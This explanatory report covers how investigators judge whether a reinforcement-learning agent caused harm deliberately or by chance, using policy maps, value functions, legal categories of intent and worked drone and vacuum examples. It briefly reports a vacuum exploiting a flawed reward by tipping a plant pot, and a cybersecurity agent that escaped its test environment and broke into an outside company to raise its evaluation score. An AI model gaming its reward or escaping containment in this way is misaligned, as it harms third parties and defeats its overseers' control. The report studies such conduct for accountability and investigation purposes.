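# Judging whether a reinforcement-learning agent acted deliberately or by chance, from its policy map and its behaviour record

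## Policies, behaviour records and what "deliberate" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, trading programs and simulated drivers. When one of these agents does harm, an investigator usually starts with a log of what happened. Often the investigator can't tell from the log whether the agent acted deliberately, because an agent that steered towards the harm and one that ran into it by bad luck can leave the same log.

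*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated crash involving a self-driving car trained by reinforcement learning. The car is at an intersection where it lacks the right of way. It detects another vehicle's right-turn signal and pulls out, but the other vehicle goes straight and they collide. Three different cars could have produced the same log. A reasonable car relied on the signal, as human drivers commonly do. An impatient car would have pulled out regardless of the signal. A pathological car was looking for chances to crash into others without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps to stage an insurance claim.

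The cars differ in what they would have done in two situations that never happened. A different turn signal could have kept only the reasonable car where it was. If the car had arrived first and the other vehicle had not signalled a turn, only the pathological car would have waited, to bait the other vehicle into crossing in front of it. The log doesn't record what a car would have done in these situations. That depends on the car's policy, the function that gives an action for each situation, and a trained agent's policy is software that an investigator can run.

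### The terms, with a vacuum cleaner

In a hypothetical example, a robot vacuum cleaner trained by reinforcement learning works in a flat where a plant pot stands on a wobbly stool. One evening the owner comes home to a broken pot and soil all over the floor.

A state is the analysis model's full description of the agent's situation at one moment. For the vacuum, this might be its floor tile, its battery charge and the locations of dirt. If the model leaves out the cat, the cat's effects will look like chance. An action is a move available to the agent, such as driving forward, turning or going back to the dock. The reward is a number the agent receives after each training step, such as one point for every gram of dirt it picks up. Designers choose the reward, and this one is flawed because the vacuum can earn more points by tipping over a plant pot and picking up the soil.

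A policy gives, for each state, the agent's action or the probabilities of its actions. A deterministic policy always selects the same action in the same state. For example, a robot vacuum might always go to its dock when its battery is under ten per cent. Under a stochastic policy, it might turn left at the end of the hallway with a probability of 70 per cent and right with a probability of 30 per cent. Papers differ on what a policy can depend on. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, assume a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, while Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, lets it depend on the whole history of states so far. A policy map shows the policy over all states, or over a stated part of them, and for the vacuum it could be a floor plan with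 an arrow on every tile.

The value function gives the total future reward expected from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. For a cleaning robot, having a full battery beside a dirty kitchen has a higher value than having a nearly flat one in a clean corridor. Most formulations discount future reward, so a point earned later counts for a little less than one earned now.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model made of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. On bare floor, the command "forward" always moves the vacuum one tile ahead. On the rug, the wheels might slip one time in ten, sending the vacuum sideways. These probabilities depend on the flat and the wheels, not on the policy. Many textbooks also include the reward in the MDP, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave it out because the probability that an agent reaches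 some event can be calculated without it.

A behaviour record is the logged sequence of states from one or more runs, along with the chosen actions if available. An example is tile 14, tile 15, tile 22, pot on the floor. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call it a trace, and theirs contains only states. They count a trace as valid if, at every step, at least one action could have led from the logged state to the next. Often more than one action could have. If tile 22 lies to the side of tile 15, for example, the vacuum could have turned or slipped on the rug.

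### Why a policy can answer questions the log cannot

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe the policy function as static once training stops, so the agent chooses an action by looking it up. Given a state, the policy returns either an action or a set of probabilities from which the program draws one.

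After an accident, a preserved copy of the policy still gives the same output for the same state as it did that day. The investigator can also give it states that never occurred, with the pot in another room, the rug gone, or no soil in the pot, and see what the agent would have done. Statements about what would have happened if something specific had been different are called counterfactuals.

Querying a policy has limits. If an agent kept learning after its release, the investigator needs the version that was running at the time. The policy will also return an action for a state far from anything in the training data, but reward may never have shaped that action. The result shows what the agent would do in that state, but is poor evidence of what training made it pursue. Finally, a query returns only the action. Working out what would have followed requires the transition probabilities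 of the MDP, which are usually estimates.

### Chosen action, executed action, outcome

"The vacuum knocked over the pot" combines a chosen action, an executed action and an outcome. The chosen action is the one the policy selected, such as "forward". The executed action is the movement the machine then made, which on the rug may have been a slide to the left. The outcome is the resulting state of the world, with the stool on its side and the pot in pieces. The executed action can differ from the chosen one because of slipping wheels, a motor fault or, for the delivery drone in Ashton's paper, a gust of wind. The same executed action can also lead to different outcomes. For example, a bump that usually leaves the stool standing will occasionally topple it.

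An MDP by itself combines these gaps into a single probability of getting from "forward on tile 15" to "pot on the floor", which covers both the slip and the wobble. Whether an investigator can separate them depends largely on what was logged. A log of both commands and positions is much more useful than a log of positions alone.

An outcome may also result from a mixture of sources. One is the agent's choice, meaning the action its policy selects or the probabilities it sets. Another is the random draw that a stochastic policy makes from those probabilities. The third is chance in the environment, which covers anything else that affected the outcome but that the agent did not choose.

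Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, offer a way to put numbers on part of this. They start from two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers. One wins a million. Both had the same expected reward, so the winner owes the difference to the draw. To carry the idea over to long sequences of decisions, the paper treats the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent, "nature", which picks the next state after the real agent has picked its action. The return of a run, which is the total reward it earned, then splits exactly:

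return = value of the starting state + effects of the agent's actions + effects of nature's moves

The effect of an action is the return expected after taking it minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. The effect of a move by nature is the value of the resulting state minus the average value of the states that could have resulted. Pan and Schölkopf call the effect of the agent's actions skill and the effect of nature's moves luck.

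When the vacuum is in front of the stool, its policy is to turn away nine times in ten and drive on one time in ten. Driving on topples the pot half the time, which yields soil worth 10 points, and nothing else earns anything. Without discounting, the value of being in front of the stool is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. On the evening in question, the vacuum drove on and the pot fell, for a return of 10, which is 9.5 above that value. Driving on was worth 5 on average, so the action accounts for 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 of the difference. The pot falling rather than staying up accounts for the other 5.

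The sum is right, but an investigator should be careful with the labels. The 4.5 points of "skill" came from a random draw, because the same policy in the same spot would have turned away nine times out of ten. One can fault the policy for allowing those odds, but a single drive into the stool is weak evidence of a settled course. If a vacuum instead has a deterministic policy that rams the stool every time, the value of the spot is 5 and the action adds nothing to it. The vacuum then scores zero for skill, and the whole surplus in a run where the pot falls counts as luck. This isn't a fault in the method, which is meant to help agents learn which of their actions improved their results. It measures departures from the agent's own average, but after a harm, an investigator often needs to know whether that average was itself directed at the harm.

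### Aim, foresight and accident

Criminal law has long sorted harms by what was going on in the mind of the person who caused them. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, collects the categories from English and American sources. Direct intent is acting in order to bring an outcome about, as an end or as a means to an end. Oblique intent is bringing about an outcome that one did not aim at but foresaw as practically certain. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of the outcome. An accident is an outcome that one's conduct helped to cause without aim, foresight or carelessness. (Between recklessness and accident lies negligence, where a person was unaware of a risk that they should have noticed.)

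If the vacuum tipped the pot so that it would have soil to collect, that would correspond to direct intent, with the broken pot as the means. If it shoved the stool aside to reach some crumbs when the pot was bound to fall, that would be oblique intent. Squeezing past the stool at full speed would be reckless, and slipping on the rug would be an accident.

The middle categories fit many reinforcement-learning agents awkwardly, because these categories require foresight and many of the agents are model-free, which means they learned which actions earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will bring about. Ashton warns that if a court insists on what the agent itself foresaw, certain designs will never count as intending to break any law, and their owners may escape liability too. Judson and colleagues avoid the question of machine minds. They argue that courts do not observe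 human intent either, but find that someone acted on purpose when the facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour, and that an investigator can hold an algorithm to the same standard. That standard seems sufficient, and it lets "aimed at" describe a pattern in what the policy selects, with no claim about an inner life.

From here on, an outcome is deliberate if it followed from what the policy selects and the policy was aimed at it. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the vacuum's sensors cannot detect the stool, and its ordinary route runs through the spot where the stool stands. The broken pot followed from the policy, but the policy was not aimed at the pot, because the vacuum would keep to the same route if the stool were moved. Or suppose the policy heads for the pot wherever the owner puts it, but that evening the cat broke it first. Then the policy was aimed at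 the outcome but did not cause it.

To show that the outcome followed from the policy, an investigator compares the record with what the policy selects in the recorded states, and checks what those actions were likely to lead to. To show that the agent aimed at the outcome, the investigator also has to examine states that never occurred, and check whether the agent's choices change to keep the outcome within reach. The reward and the value function can also help show aim. An agent can aim at an outcome even when it is unlikely to succeed. Ashton's 2021 article gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely, but who has still directly intended the death if the bullet strikes.

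On this usage, an obliquely intended outcome is not deliberate, because the agent did not aim at it. It can still be just as serious in law, and English courts have accepted oblique intent as sufficient for murder in some cases.

### Who needs to know

Developers need to know whether an agent acted deliberately because the repair depends on it. A vacuum that slipped needs better wheels or more clearance around the stool. If it was trying to get to the soil, the reward is wrong, and retraining on the same reward will probably bring the behaviour back. Ashton distinguishes between the programmer's problem, which is to ensure beforehand that an agent never intends to break the law, and the prosecutor's, which is to establish afterwards that it did intend to.

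Auditors face this question with much larger records. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, mentions a cybersecurity agent that escaped its test environment and broke into an outside company to get a higher evaluation score. The recovered log contained roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues expect the law to hold manufacturers to a stricter standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or by accident. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes drew a similar distinction when he remarked that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Hilbert would object to speaking of the agent's intentions at all. In his account, every machine-learning system has an objective that some person specified, and responsibility lies with the people who chose the objective, the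 training data and the conditions of use. He reads recent American cases this way, including one in which a jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

Even if only people can be responsible, the investigation still matters, because their case depends partly on whether the system they built was steering towards the harm. Ashton suggests that an algorithm's intent could be useful, though not conclusive, evidence of its owner's state of mind. Looking only at the programmer works best when the programmer wrote the behaviour in question. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the going rate, the court examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the deterministic trading program. With a learned policy, the decisive rule may be one that nobody wrote.

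People also have something like a policy, a set of dispositions to act in certain ways in situations that may never arise, but a court cannot inspect it directly. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Nobody can return a defendant to the moment before the act, change one detail and watch what he does. A court can ask him what he would have done, but he may lie or not know. Investigators can inspect an agent's stored policy and test what it would do in altered situations as often as they like, provided that whoever controls the software gives them access.

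A learned policy contains actions, or the probabilities of actions, and an investigator has to infer from them what the agent was aiming at. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that in an older kind of agent, which programmers built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, one could read the intentions directly from the code.

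## One flight path, two policies: the drone example

Ashton's 2020 preprint contains an example small enough to check by hand. A delivery drone has to fly the shortest distance across a city from a depot to a destination. The city is a grid of nine squares, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. The depot is at A1 and the destination is at C3. At each move the drone can go up, right, or diagonally up and to the right, within the grid. The centre square, B2, is a no-fly zone, perhaps because a hospital or an airport lies below, and it is a crime to fly over it intentionally.

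A move up or right earns a reward of −1. A diagonal move earns −1.4, its length rounded to one decimal place and made negative. The drone gets no other reward, so the value of a square is the negative of the distance left to fly under the drone's policy. Ashton gives values for a calm version of the example and a windy one, and the values differ only at A1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 (destination) |
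| **2** | −2.4 | −1.4 (no-fly zone) | −1.0 |
| **1** | −2.8 calm, −3.4 windy (start) | −2.4 | −2.0 |

Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent choose an action that can foreseeably cause the consequence, and that it desire or aim at that consequence. He looks for the choice in the policy and the desire in the value function.

### The calm flight and the windy flight

In the calm version, the drone always moves the way it steers. Its policy arrow at A1 points diagonally, and it flies from A1 through B2 to C3. Its own choice at A1 therefore puts it in the no-fly zone at B2. The value at A1 is −2.8, the total penalty for two diagonal moves. No other route on the grid is that short, so the value must be based on a route through B2. Ashton concludes that the drone directly intended to enter the zone. The drone entered only because B2 was a shortcut, but direct intent covers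 means as well as ends.

In the windy version, strong winter gusts sometimes push the drone in a direction it did not choose. Whenever a gust blows, it overrides the drone's steering completely. The drone passes through B2 again, but this time its arrow at A1 points up, towards A2, so the wind must have carried it into the zone. The value at A1 is −3.4, which is the cost of the route round the zone: 1 to go up to A2, 1.4 for the diagonal to B3 and 1 to go right to C3. This drone did not intend to enter. (Anyone who looks up the preprint should follow its figure captions. The main text calls the zone B1 in places, and it drops the "not" from the conclusion of the windy case.)

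| Evidence | Calm version | Windy version | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path in the behaviour record | A1, B2, C3 | A1, B2, C3 | The drone entered the zone |
| Policy arrow at A1 | Diagonal | Up | The move the drone chose |
| Value at A1 | −2.8 | −3.4 | The length of the journey it was set to make |

The value of −3.4 at A1 doesn't show whether the drone would go round the zone or enter it. A drone could go through the zone by flying up to A2, right into B2 and then diagonally to C3, and the penalties on that route, 1 + 1 + 1.4, also add up to 3.4. A drone following this route would have the same value and the same arrow at A1 as Ashton's windy drone. Only the arrow at A2 would differ, pointing diagonally to B3 if the drone is going round the zone and right to B2 if it is going in.

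Ashton also argues that B2 was the most desirable place for the calm drone to go, since it had the highest value of the squares next to A1. This can't distinguish the two drones, because B2 is also the highest-valued neighbour in the windy version.

The values are more useful in a test for disappointment that Ashton and Franklin suggest. It resembles a test they quote from Duff's work on criminal liability, under which an agent intends an effect if the agent would regard the action as a failure without it. Suppose something had pushed the calm drone to A2 instead of B2. Its journey would have grown from 2.8 to at least 3.4, so missing B2 would have been a setback. The windy drone's plan was to miss B2. The gust shortened its trip by 0.6, but the flight would not have failed without it.

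### Why an investigator needs both the map and the record

An investigator who has only the path cannot tell the two flights apart. A record that included the drone's steering commands would help, since it would show "diagonal" for one flight and "up" for the other. But the windy drone never reached A2, so no log of its flight contains the command it would have given there, and that command determines whether it was heading around the zone or into it. The policy map does include that command, as the arrow for A2.

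The map alone does not show what happened. The calm drone's map shows that it would fly through B2 on a still day, but not whether it took off or whether a gust pushed it off course. The windy drone's map has no arrow into B2 along its route, so someone who saw only that map would conclude that the zone was safe.

Even together, the policy map and the behaviour record cannot always show whether the drone caused its entry into B2. Suppose the drone with the diagonal arrow is flying in the windy city, and a gust blows it diagonally into B2 just as it leaves A1. The gust moved it, but the drone would have gone there anyway. Ashton leaves the definition of causality open in his preprint, partly because simple definitions break down in cases with two sufficient causes, such as this one. An investigator would also want a wind log, but even a perfect one would not settle whether the drone "caused"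 the entry. This matters less for judging the drone's aim, which the arrow shows. English courts can convict a person of an attempt even when the intended result never happens, and the drone's steering would be the natural counterpart to an attempt.

How much of this evidence a case requires depends on the rule. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) sorts rules by what they forbid. If a drone has to stay away from a volcano for its own safety, a record of its positions is enough, because it makes no difference whether it steered there or the wind blew it there. Other rules forbid causing a state rather than being in it. For instance, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions, which can also arise without the algorithm. To apply such a rule, an investigator needs the algorithm's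 actions and a causal model of the market. Rules about intent may also require the agent's reward function or its estimates of value. The ban on intentionally flying over B2 is a rule about intent, so the example needs all three rows of evidence.

### The drone that cuts the corner only when it rains

In another version of the example, the city is mostly sunny, but rain makes the route round the edge harder to fly than the route through the centre. The drone's policy is to fly A1, A2, B3, C3 in dry weather, which keeps it out of the zone, and A1, B2, C3 in rain. Ashton calls this conditional intent, because the drone intends to pass through B2 if it rains.

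A map with one arrow per square can't show this policy, because A1 needs two arrows. The correct map covers eighteen states, the nine squares in dry weather and the same nine in rain.

Leaving out the rain can reverse the verdict. Suppose an investigator queries the policy with the rain input set to "dry" and draws the nine arrows it returns. The arrow at A1 points up, but the record from a wet Tuesday shows the drone in B2. The map and record match the windy case, so the investigator wrongly attributes the drone's deliberate entry to a gust.

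An investigator who works from logs can instead mistake a deterministic policy for a stochastic one. If it rains on one day in five and the logs don't record the weather, the drone will seem to draw a bad move at random about 20 per cent of the time, when in fact it takes the diagonal every time it rains.

The rain changes which way the drone steers, so it has to be part of the state on the policy map. The gusts in the windy version change only where the drone ends up, so they belong in the transition probabilities. If the drone had a wind sensor and steered differently in strong wind, the wind would have to go on the map too. An analyst can start by checking which inputs the policy program reads, but this may mislead, because a drone without a rain sensor might still detect rain indirectly, for example through the extra load on its motors.

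An operator might plead that the drone usually respects the zone and enters it only under a certain condition, such as rain. Ashton compares this with *Holloway v. United States*, in which a man accused of carjacking argued that he had threatened to kill the car's occupants only if they refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, but Ashton's 2021 article notes that other courts have found conditional intent insufficient for certain crimes. This disagreement matters mainly for a drone that is still waiting for rain. Once it is raining and the drone steers for B2, the condition has been met, and the entry is as deliberate as in the calm case.

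### A gust model with numbers

Ashton gives no probabilities for his wind, so from here on this report uses its own gust model, with numbers invented for illustration. At A1, A2, B1 and B2, where all three moves are possible, the chosen move succeeds with probability 0.8 and each of the other two happens with probability 0.1. In the top row and the right-hand column, only one move keeps the drone on the grid, and that move always succeeds. The drone is penalised for the distance it actually flies.

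A drone that steers up from A1 reaches A2 eight times in ten, B1 one time in ten and B2 one time in ten. If it steers diagonally, it reaches B2 eight times in ten. Both policies can produce the path A1, B2, C3, but not equally often.

The modelled wind is easier to fly in than real wind. Ashton's gusts can blow in any direction, while the model's gusts can only swap one forward move for another. Each modelled gust is also independent of the last, whereas real wind tends to persist.

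### Not deliberate, but perhaps reckless

Suppose the drone that goes round the zone flies in this wind, and a gust pushes it into B2. It did not aim for the zone, so the entry was not deliberate. But it is still fair to ask whether it was acceptable to fly right beside the zone in wind that could carry it in.

Better steering would not have removed the danger, because every route from A1 that avoids B2 goes through A2 or B1, which both border the zone. The only safe choice would have been to stay on the ground, but Ashton's drone has no action for that. Whoever designed it without a "wait" command, or sent it out in that wind, made the decision that matters most here.

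Recklessness in English law requires awareness of the risk. The House of Lords adopted that test for criminal damage in *R v G & R* (2003). Some boys had set fire to newspapers, thrown them under a wheelie bin outside a shop and left. According to the e-lawresources summary of the case, they assumed the papers would burn out by themselves. The fire spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the convictions because a person who should have noticed a risk but didn't is not reckless.

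Whether a drone can be "aware" of gusts depends on its design. A model-based drone plans with a model of the world, and if that model includes the one-in-ten chance of drifting into B2, an investigator can find the number there. A model-free drone has no such estimate, even if it trained in gusty weather for months and the arrows in its policy map suit those conditions well.

The drone's value function is little help either. The value at A1 for the route round the zone is about −3.42 with the gusts included and −3.4 without them, because the shortcuts and detours the gusts cause nearly cancel out. The drone is penalised only for distance, not for entering the zone, so its values could not reflect the danger even if its training had included a thousand accidental entries.

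A court could drop the requirement of awareness and ask what a reasonable drone, or a reasonable person, would have foreseen. It could also examine the conduct of the people involved. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) illustrates recklessness with a driver who knows the brakes are bad, and negligence with one who has never had them checked. By that analogy, an operator who had the gust figures and launched anyway would be reckless, and one who never measured the wind would be negligent. The paper argues that developers have a duty to test their systems extensively before release for this reason. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) carries an argument close to Hilbert's, which treats AI programs as "risky agents without intent" and looks to the people behind them. That seems the better approach for a model-free drone, because a search for awareness in the machine itself will probably find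 none.

To be reckless, an agent must be aware of the risk, and the risk must also be unreasonable to take. No fixed percentage settles whether it is. Ashton notes that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, the risk must be "substantial and unjustifiable" in light of the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* adds that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the purpose is proper, and gives surgery as an example. Rushing a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest might justify a one-in-ten chance of a drone crossing a police compound. The same chance would be harder to justify for a noodle delivery, particularly if the wind was due to drop within the hour.

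Repeated flights weaken the operator's position. Ashton warns that a small chance of harm becomes a large one when a machine takes it repeatedly. Even if we count only the gusts at A1, a drone that steers round the zone is more likely than not to enter it at least once in seven flights. The operator may be able to call each entry an accident, but after the first few will find it difficult to claim ignorance of the risk.

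## Drawing the policy map

The drone's map needed nine arrows in dry weather and eighteen once it included rain. With a preserved policy and a list of states that short, an analyst can draw the map exactly. For each state on the list, a small program sets the policy's inputs to match, runs the policy once and records the action or probabilities it returns. The list includes squares the drone never flew over, such as A2.

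### Arrows, probabilities and values

A deterministic policy needs one arrow per state. For a stochastic one, the analyst can draw several arrows with lengths in proportion to the probabilities, or simply print the numbers. It also helps to add a value for each available action, usually called its Q-value. This is the total future reward expected if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards. Three of the calm drone's squares have these Q-values:

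| Square | Up | Right | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (start) | −3.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 |
| A2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| B2 (no-fly zone) | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

At A1, the diagonal scores 0.6 higher than the other moves, so the reward favoured it during training. At A2, moving right leads into the no-fly zone and the diagonal goes round it, but both earn the same reward, so two drones trained on this reward could easily end up with different arrows there. On a map without values, the arrow at A2 would look as settled as the one at A1.

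On this grid, anyone can calculate the Q-values by adding up distances. A trained network usually gives only estimates of them. Some agents never learn Q-values, so the analyst has to estimate them by simulation.

### When the table outgrows the page

Suppose the vacuum's policy depends on which of the flat's 100 floor tiles it is on and on five yes-or-no conditions: whether the battery is low, the bin is full, the rug is down, the cat is in the room and the pot has soil in it. The conditions can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways, so the table has 100 × 32 = 3,200 states. Five more yes-or-no conditions would raise that to 102,400.

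A computer can quickly run a small policy on all 3,200 states, but the result is hard to view because a floor plan with 100 arrows covers only one of the 32 combinations. Such a picture is a slice, a map of some variables with the others held at stated values. Its arrows are exact, but it leaves out the other 3,100 states. The caption has to give the fixed values, or a reader will take the slice for the whole policy.

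The natural first slice uses the conditions on the evening of the accident. The analyst can then change one condition at a time, which makes six floor plans in all. If the arrows stop pointing at the stool when the soil is removed, the soil affects where the vacuum heads. But this method can miss a cause when another condition is enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose the vacuum heads for the stool if there is soil in the pot, and also if the battery is low, because the dock is behind the stool. If both were true that evening, removing only the soil changes no arrows, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the soil made no difference. The analyst needs a slice with both conditions changed to find this out. Covering every pair adds ten floor plans, for sixteen out of the 32.

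A projection instead combines the hidden conditions into one picture. The crudest way is to average over them, but this can make a fixed rule look like a random choice, as missing weather data did in the drone's logs. It is safer to draw one slice and shade every tile where some combination of the hidden conditions would change the arrow. The shading doesn't show how the arrow changes, but it does show the reader which tiles to check.

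### Arrows over a whole maze

An analyst can make a table or a slice of even a complex policy, because she only has to run it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, drew arrow maps for a neural network with 3.5 million parameters. Another team had trained it to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network takes in a picture of the whole maze and returns the probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The researchers placed the mouse on each open square in turn, ran the network and drew an arrow on the square.

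Each arrow's horizontal part is the probability of right minus the probability of left, and its vertical part is the probability of up minus that of down. The arrow is easy to read but loses information, because five probabilities that add up to one contain four independent numbers and an arrow can show only two. A mouse that goes left half the time and right half the time gets no arrow, and neither does a mouse that always stays put. This hardly matters for a first look at a policy, but if going left or right led to the harm, the analyst should print all five probabilities.

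In one maze, the arrows led to the cheese from nearby squares. From elsewhere, they led towards the top right, where the cheese had always been during training, but stopped short of the corner. A single run couldn't have shown this, because it passes through only some of the squares.

Still, an arrow map shows the policy for only one arrangement of walls and cheese. A maze with 300 open squares has a separate map for each place the cheese could be, and the network can face any number of mazes. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and ignored it in others, so a person shown one map could misjudge the policy. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The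 distances help predict the policy's behaviour, but they can't replace querying the policy in the maze where something went wrong.

Two of their other displays would be useful after an accident. The first is a difference map, which shows how the arrows changed when the researchers altered the network's internal signals so that it mostly ignored the cheese. An analyst could make one for the vacuum, showing how its arrows differ with and without soil in the pot, instead of comparing two maps by eye.

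The other is a heatmap that scores each square by how readily the policy takes the mouse there from the start. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path, which makes near and distant squares comparable. This is different from the probability of arriving. If every move on a 20-step path has a probability of 0.9, the square scores 0.9, but the mouse follows the whole path only about 12 per cent of the time. The 12 per cent figure is the relevant one for judging how likely an outcome was.

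### Putting questions to the table

An analyst can also keep the whole table in the computer and look up entries as needed, instead of choosing slices in advance. *Why?* (2022), by Mishra, Soni and colleagues, presents an interface for this called PolicyExplainer. They tried it on a taxi in a small grid (500 states), a program that recommends HIV drugs (568 states) and a robot that moves boxes (10,368 states).

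The interface shows the policy as a scatter plot with one dot per state. Similar states are close together, and each dot's colour shows the action. The interface also lists Q-values and lets the user run the agent forward from a chosen state. It answers questions with a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches an action. Mishra and colleagues trained the tree on the complete table of states and actions, and it chose the same action as the policy in at least 99 per cent of states.

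A user can ask the program three kinds of question. For "Why this action?", it shows the tests that the state passed on its way down the tree. For "Why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken the other action, and shows the tests for both states. For "When does it take this action?", it shows the three branches that cover the most states. In one demonstration, the box-moving robot has room for two boxes but carries only one at a time. The user asks why it moved on instead of picking up the second box, and then when it picks boxes up at all. The answers show that it picks up a box only when its hands are empty.

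These answers give only the conditions for an action. If someone asks why the drone flew diagonally from A1, the tree can return "because it was at A1 and it was raining", which is useful but doesn't explain what the drone was trying to achieve. The interface also favours common cases, so a rule that applies in only a handful of states won't make the top three, even though it may be the one that applied during the accident. And which state is "most similar" depends on how the program measures differences. If it counts a change of weather and a move to the next square as one step each, it may offer a neighbouring square when the same square in dry weather would be a more informative comparison.

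PolicyExplainer also ranks states by how much the choice of action matters, measured as the best Q-value minus the average. For the calm drone, A1 scores 0.4 and A2 only 0.2. But the arrow at A2 showed whether the windy drone was heading round the zone or into it. The ranking is based on reward, and the drone's reward did not depend on the zone.

Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tested PolicyExplainer against an older method that explains in text. Each student used both, in varying order, with three trials for each kind of question, and said when they thought they had understood. "Why" questions took an average of 39.7 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 97.8 with text, and "why not" questions took 58.5 and 86.9. The times for "when" questions were almost the same (56.2 and 55.8), but the text averages leave out trials in which students gave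 up. The students also rated the visual explanations as significantly easier to understand and more trustworthy. Three HIV researchers who used the system over several weeks also liked it.

This is good evidence that people prefer the pictures and read them faster. It is weaker evidence that the pictures give investigators what they need, because the students explained answers they had been shown and did not have to predict the agent's action in a new state. The students correctly interpreted every explanation they finished reading, visual or textual, so the two methods did not differ in accuracy.

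### Readable stand-ins and summaries

The decision tree is a simpler policy that copies the original and that people can read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such copies from policies that designers train in a readable form from the start. The second kind needs no copy, so there is no doubt about whether a copy is faithful, but it only helps if the designers chose it before the accident.

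Recent work has extended stand-ins to Atari games, where the state is a screen of pixels. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describe the same two tests with people. In the first, participants get a game state and the stand-in policy and work out by hand what the agent would do. In the second, they watch pairs of clips, one played by the original and one by the stand-in, and rate how much they trust each. The first test is closer to an investigator's task than a rating of clarity would be, but someone can read a stand-in perfectly and still be wrong about the original. Trust ratings won't reveal this error, because two policies can look equally sensible on screen and still differ in the state under investigation.

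People's preferences can be a poor guide to which display helps them understand a policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary of how several agents divide up a task with an existing one. The twenty participants used both. They answered questions about how the agents coordinated better with the new summary but showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the existing one looked like a familiar flowchart. Anyone choosing a display for a court or an inquiry should test whether people answer correctly with it, as well as asking which one they prefer.

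### Starting the agent somewhere else

All these displays show the agent's action in a state, but not what would have followed. Another approach is to put the agent in a new situation and record what it does. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, point out that ordinary recordings may be nearly useless for showing how an agent behaves in new situations. A well-trained agent that always starts in the same room may take almost the same path every time, so no selection of clips will show it anywhere else.

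Frost and colleagues use legal moves to bring the agent to a random state, because many states that one can write down could never occur. They run the agent normally, pause it at a random moment, and let a second policy that only explores control it for a fixed number of steps. Then they return control to the original policy and record what the agent does. For the vacuum, this would mean steering it by remote control to the far side of the stool, then letting it run on its own again.

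Clips like these show the consequences, including slips and wobbles, that a map of arrows leaves out. But ten clips cover only ten starting points, and each starting point needs more than one clip if the policy or the environment is random. The method also can't cover a situation that no legal move leads to, or one in which the physics has changed throughout.

The researchers tested the idea online with a simple agent in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten clips and then answered ten questions. In the first task, the agent started in a part of the grid where it usually failed, and participants had to pick out its real behaviour from three videos, so guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Those who had seen clips from varied starting points scored 36.4 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for those who had seen ordinary clips and 14.6 per cent for those who had seen clips chosen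 for their decisive moments. Each group had ten people. In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from starting points in all four rooms. The scores, in the same order, were 69.0, 63.2 and 64.1 per cent, with no statistically significant difference.

Viewers of the varied clips did barely better than guessing, which is disappointing in such a small world. The 4 per cent for the ordinary clips is more striking. Those clips came from the room where the agent did well, so viewers probably chose the wrong video that showed an agent always succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. If a manufacturer shows a jury ten clips of normal operation, the jurors may end up worse informed than if they had seen none.

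### Maps built from records

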